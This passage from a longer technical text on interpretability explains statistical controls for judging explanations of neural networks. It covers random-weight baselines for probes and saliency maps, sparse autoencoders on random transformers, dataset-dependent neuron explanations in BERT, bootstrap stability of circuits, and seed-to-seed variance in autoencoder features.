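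The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher chooses a score, such as the probe's accuracy, and measures it on the trained network. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on B copies with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

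Comparing probes with those on random copies made a large difference in three experiments, each with 100 copies. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The third experiment used Pythia-160M, another small language model, and predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained model's final layers accounted for clearly more than that.

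Given the sentiment result, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT has learned to represent sentiment, although it may still have done so. The choice of random network also matters, because randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests what the later layers add.

### Heatmaps that ignore the weights

Researchers had used random networks as controls for pictures some years earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. If a heatmap shows what the network has learned, it should change as the learned weights disappear. But heatmaps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers the team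 randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network.

Other methods passed or failed depending on how the team compared the heatmaps. With Integrated Gradients, a bird was still recognisable in the heatmap after the team randomised several blocks of layers. But each pixel in these heatmaps also has a sign, which shows whether it counts for or against the label. When the team included the signs, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began, a change that people judging by eye could easily have missed.

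In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks could not have learned what distinguishes a zero from other digits, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the zero.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images used. If an image contains a single object, a heatmap may mark that object for almost any network. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, and the paper concluded that such checks give no reason to prefer ordinary gradients. A failed check therefore depends on both the method and the images. But the original finding still matters for anyone who uses Guided Backpropagation on ordinary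 photographs, because the heatmap would have looked the same with random weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model, on the model before training, and on versions with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding.

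They then picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, and they scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens that Chen examined. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

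A description of a random model's feature can nevertheless be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ · log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Features of the random models had low entropy at every depth, so they mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers. The single-token features resemble those in Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights.

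Heap and colleagues conclude from the similar scores that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. They also suggest a more charitable reading, in which text is already sparse because most words are rare, and a random network may pass this structure on for the autoencoder to recover correctly. Some earlier results seem to contradict theirs. Bricken and colleagues found that automatic scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and another team found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that their own gap between trained and random models was also wider for small models. They add that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that words are.

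These results are compatible if we separate what a feature responds to from what the model learned. A description score tests whether a feature responds to, for example, the word "file", which can be true even in a random network. To show that the model learned to detect the word, we need to compare it with an untrained model. Similarly, if an untrained unit happens to respond to a colour, a picture showing that colour would be accurate without showing anything learned.

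### One neuron, three datasets

A random network can't reveal whether an explanation depends on the examples that researchers happened to look at. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* tested this with 624,712 sentences from four collections. The researchers listed the sentences that most activated each neuron in the trained model's last layer, separately for each collection. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of these three:

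| Collection | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They describe an event and begin with its date |
| Novels | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which of four collections each set came from, but not whether it contained a neuron's top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 randomly chosen neurons (80 per cent), compared with 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14 per cent), so the patterns were mostly real. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 cases (82 per cent).

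The researchers trace this to how BERT arranges sentences. Those with similar meanings have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The ten northernmost towns in a country tend to have things in common because neighbouring towns are often alike, but what they share differs from country to country and isn't what "north" means. The top examples along almost any direction will likewise resemble each other, so a clear theme in one collection is weak evidence about the neuron.

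Image researchers face the same problem when they take all their dataset examples from ImageNet. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are breeds of dog, so the top examples for a unit that responds to fur will probably be mostly dogs. Activation maximisation has an advantage here because its search doesn't use a collection of photographs. Methods with learned priors lose some of this advantage, as does VITAL, which relies on reference photographs.

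### Resampling the evidence for a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an explanation changes when the data change slightly. They studied circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. A circuit is a set of connections that produce some behaviour, such as choosing a verb form that agrees with its noun. To find one, a program estimates how much the output would change if each connection carried the signal from an altered sentence. It averages these effects over many sentences and keeps the connections with the largest average effects.

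The team made 100 new datasets by drawing from the original at random with replacement, so that some sentences appeared more than once and others not at all. They searched for the circuit again in each dataset and compared the results using the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The average overlap between circuits was 0.56 over all models and tasks. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Overlap was higher when the team generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the sentences (0.80), but these averages are not strictly comparable because the team did no paraphrasing for one of the three tasks.

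The search settings mattered even more in some cases. On a task about which years come later than a given year, the search found a circuit of 10 connections in one of the Llama models under one setting and a circuit of 28 under another. The two had only three connections in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet their answers differed from the full model's at similar rates, 20 per cent for the first and 19 per cent for the second. If a paper reported only one of these circuits, readers would not know that the other existed.

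Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. They acknowledge that the index counts every connection equally, so a circuit may have a stable core even if other connections change from one dataset to the next. Their results concern one family of search methods on simple language tasks, and the figures shouldn't be applied to images.

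More data does not always settle which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input X is either 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the output perfectly, so no number of ordinary inputs can distinguish them. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output changes to 1, which the circuit with only B doesn't predict. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit with only A, so the full explanation must include both units. Without such interventions, a program that always listed A first would report A in every run and look perfectly stable.

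### New seeds for the same autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders vary between runs even when the data stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed for the starting weights. Features have no fixed order, so they used a program to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. Similarity was the cosine between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 by both measures they used.

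Only 42 per cent of the 32,768 features learned from the Pythia layer were shared between runs. For Llama 3 8B, with an autoencoder of about 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Older types of autoencoder were more stable, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found more than 90 per cent of features in common.

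Features that appear in only one run can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, although the feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, but they also report that a significant fraction of the features found in only one run scored well. The instability mainly undermines claims about the whole dictionary, such as "these are the model's features" or "the model has no feature for lying". It also gives authors another way to report selectively, because they can retrain an autoencoder until it contains a feature they like.

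Fel, Lubana and colleagues (*Archetypal SAE*, 2025) found similar instability in vision models and proposed keeping each feature's direction close to a weighted average of real activations, which they first summarise as 32,000 cluster centres. They trained each type of dictionary four times on the image model DINOv2, with different seeds. The agreement in the table is the average cosine similarity after pairing.

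| Dictionary | Agreement between seeds | Variation in activations reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original type of sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 84% |
| TopK, a newer type | 0.54 | 90% |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.93 | 55% |
| Archetypal, with small deviations allowed | 0.93 | 89% |

The archetypal version is about as stable as matrix factorisation and reproduces the activations much better. But the published code outline gives the averaging weights the same starting values in every run, whereas ordinary autoencoders usually start from random directions. If the cluster centres were also the same, the four dictionaries began with identical features, which may explain part of their agreement. Starting the TopK autoencoder from the same centres in every run would show how much agreement a shared starting point produces.

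Fel and colleagues have better evidence that the features are accurate. They made 12 collections of collages from known objects, such as different gems, and tested whether each object got its own feature. The archetypal version recovered the objects more accurately than the alternatives.

### Averaging over pairs of runs

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how well several runs agree and give a general formula. If K runs produce the sets of features F₁ to F_K, then

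stability = 1 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Align can be any measure of similarity between two sets, such as the average cosine after pairing. The sum includes each pair in both orders, which is why the formula divides by K(K − 1). Suppose three runs have similarities of 0.8 (runs 1 and 2), 0.6 (runs 1 and 3) and 0.7 (runs 2 and 3). Each number appears twice, so the stability is

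(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 6 = 4.2 / 6 = 0.7

An average can hide an odd run. Pairwise similarities of 1, 0.55 and 0.55 also average 0.7, but two of those runs are identical and the third is quite different. With only a few runs, authors can easily report the similarity for every pair. Three runs still give only three independent results, however many comparisons authors make between them. Barez and colleagues point out that a reader can't confidently attribute a difference between two types of autoencoder to their design if it is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same type.

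### Four ways to repeat a visualisation

"We repeated it and got the same picture" can refer to several different experiments.

| What the researcher changes | What agreement supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The seed for the starting noise | The search reaches similar images from different starts | Whether the unit also responds to something else |
| The regulariser or its strength | The content doesn't depend on one particular setting | Whether all the settings share a bias, for example towards smooth images |
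| The dataset, for dataset examples | The theme is not peculiar to one collection | How the unit responds to inputs that neither collection contains |
| The weights, by retraining with a new seed | Training regularly produces a unit of this kind | Whether the picture of the original unit is accurate |

Rerunning a visualisation with a new image seed is the repeat that takes the least compute. If ten independent runs all show fur, a researcher can be fairly confident that at least three quarters of runs would, because if only 74 per cent did, all ten would show fur only about 5 per cent of the time. If two runs produce different images with similarly high activations, this suggests that the unit responds to two things. If one activation is much lower, the search that produced that image may have got stuck.

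Changing the regulariser setting is a harder test, and more relevant to selective reporting, because researchers often choose settings by looking at the results. The difference between the Fourier and CPPN images in the planted-fault experiments shows how much a single setting can matter. A paper should therefore show the same units under several settings, including a weak regulariser, and report which parts of the images stay the same.

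Repeating the work on a retrained network takes more preparation. Unit numbers are arbitrary, so unit 143 in the new network need not correspond to unit 143 in the old one. The researcher has to find the original unit's counterpart, for example the unit whose activations on the same photographs are most similar, and should do this before making any synthetic images. Otherwise they could search thousands of pictures for one that looks right. If there is no counterpart, the original picture may still be accurate, but it shows a feature of one network rather than a regular result of training. Hilton and colleagues did something similar when they trained two CoinRun networks at each training-set size and rated the features of both.

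Synthetic images also need a baseline for agreement, because images made by the same method share a style. Suppose that images of the same unit from different seeds have an average similarity of 0.7, and images of different units have a similarity of 0.65. Measured from that baseline, the agreement is only

(0.70 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.14

Most of the 0.7 reflects what the method does to every image. A similar test could show people an image of a unit from one run and ask them to choose its partner from another run among images of eight units. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. Repeating the test with images from a random network would show how much of their success depended on what the trained network had learned.

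Repeated runs cannot prove that a picture is right. Guided Backpropagation produces the same heatmaps every time, but it also produced the same heatmaps when the network's weights were random. For the neuron in *SPADE* that was active in two regions, a hundred runs with new seeds would have given similar results and missed the smaller region. Sampling inputs from the whole range of activations could have revealed it.
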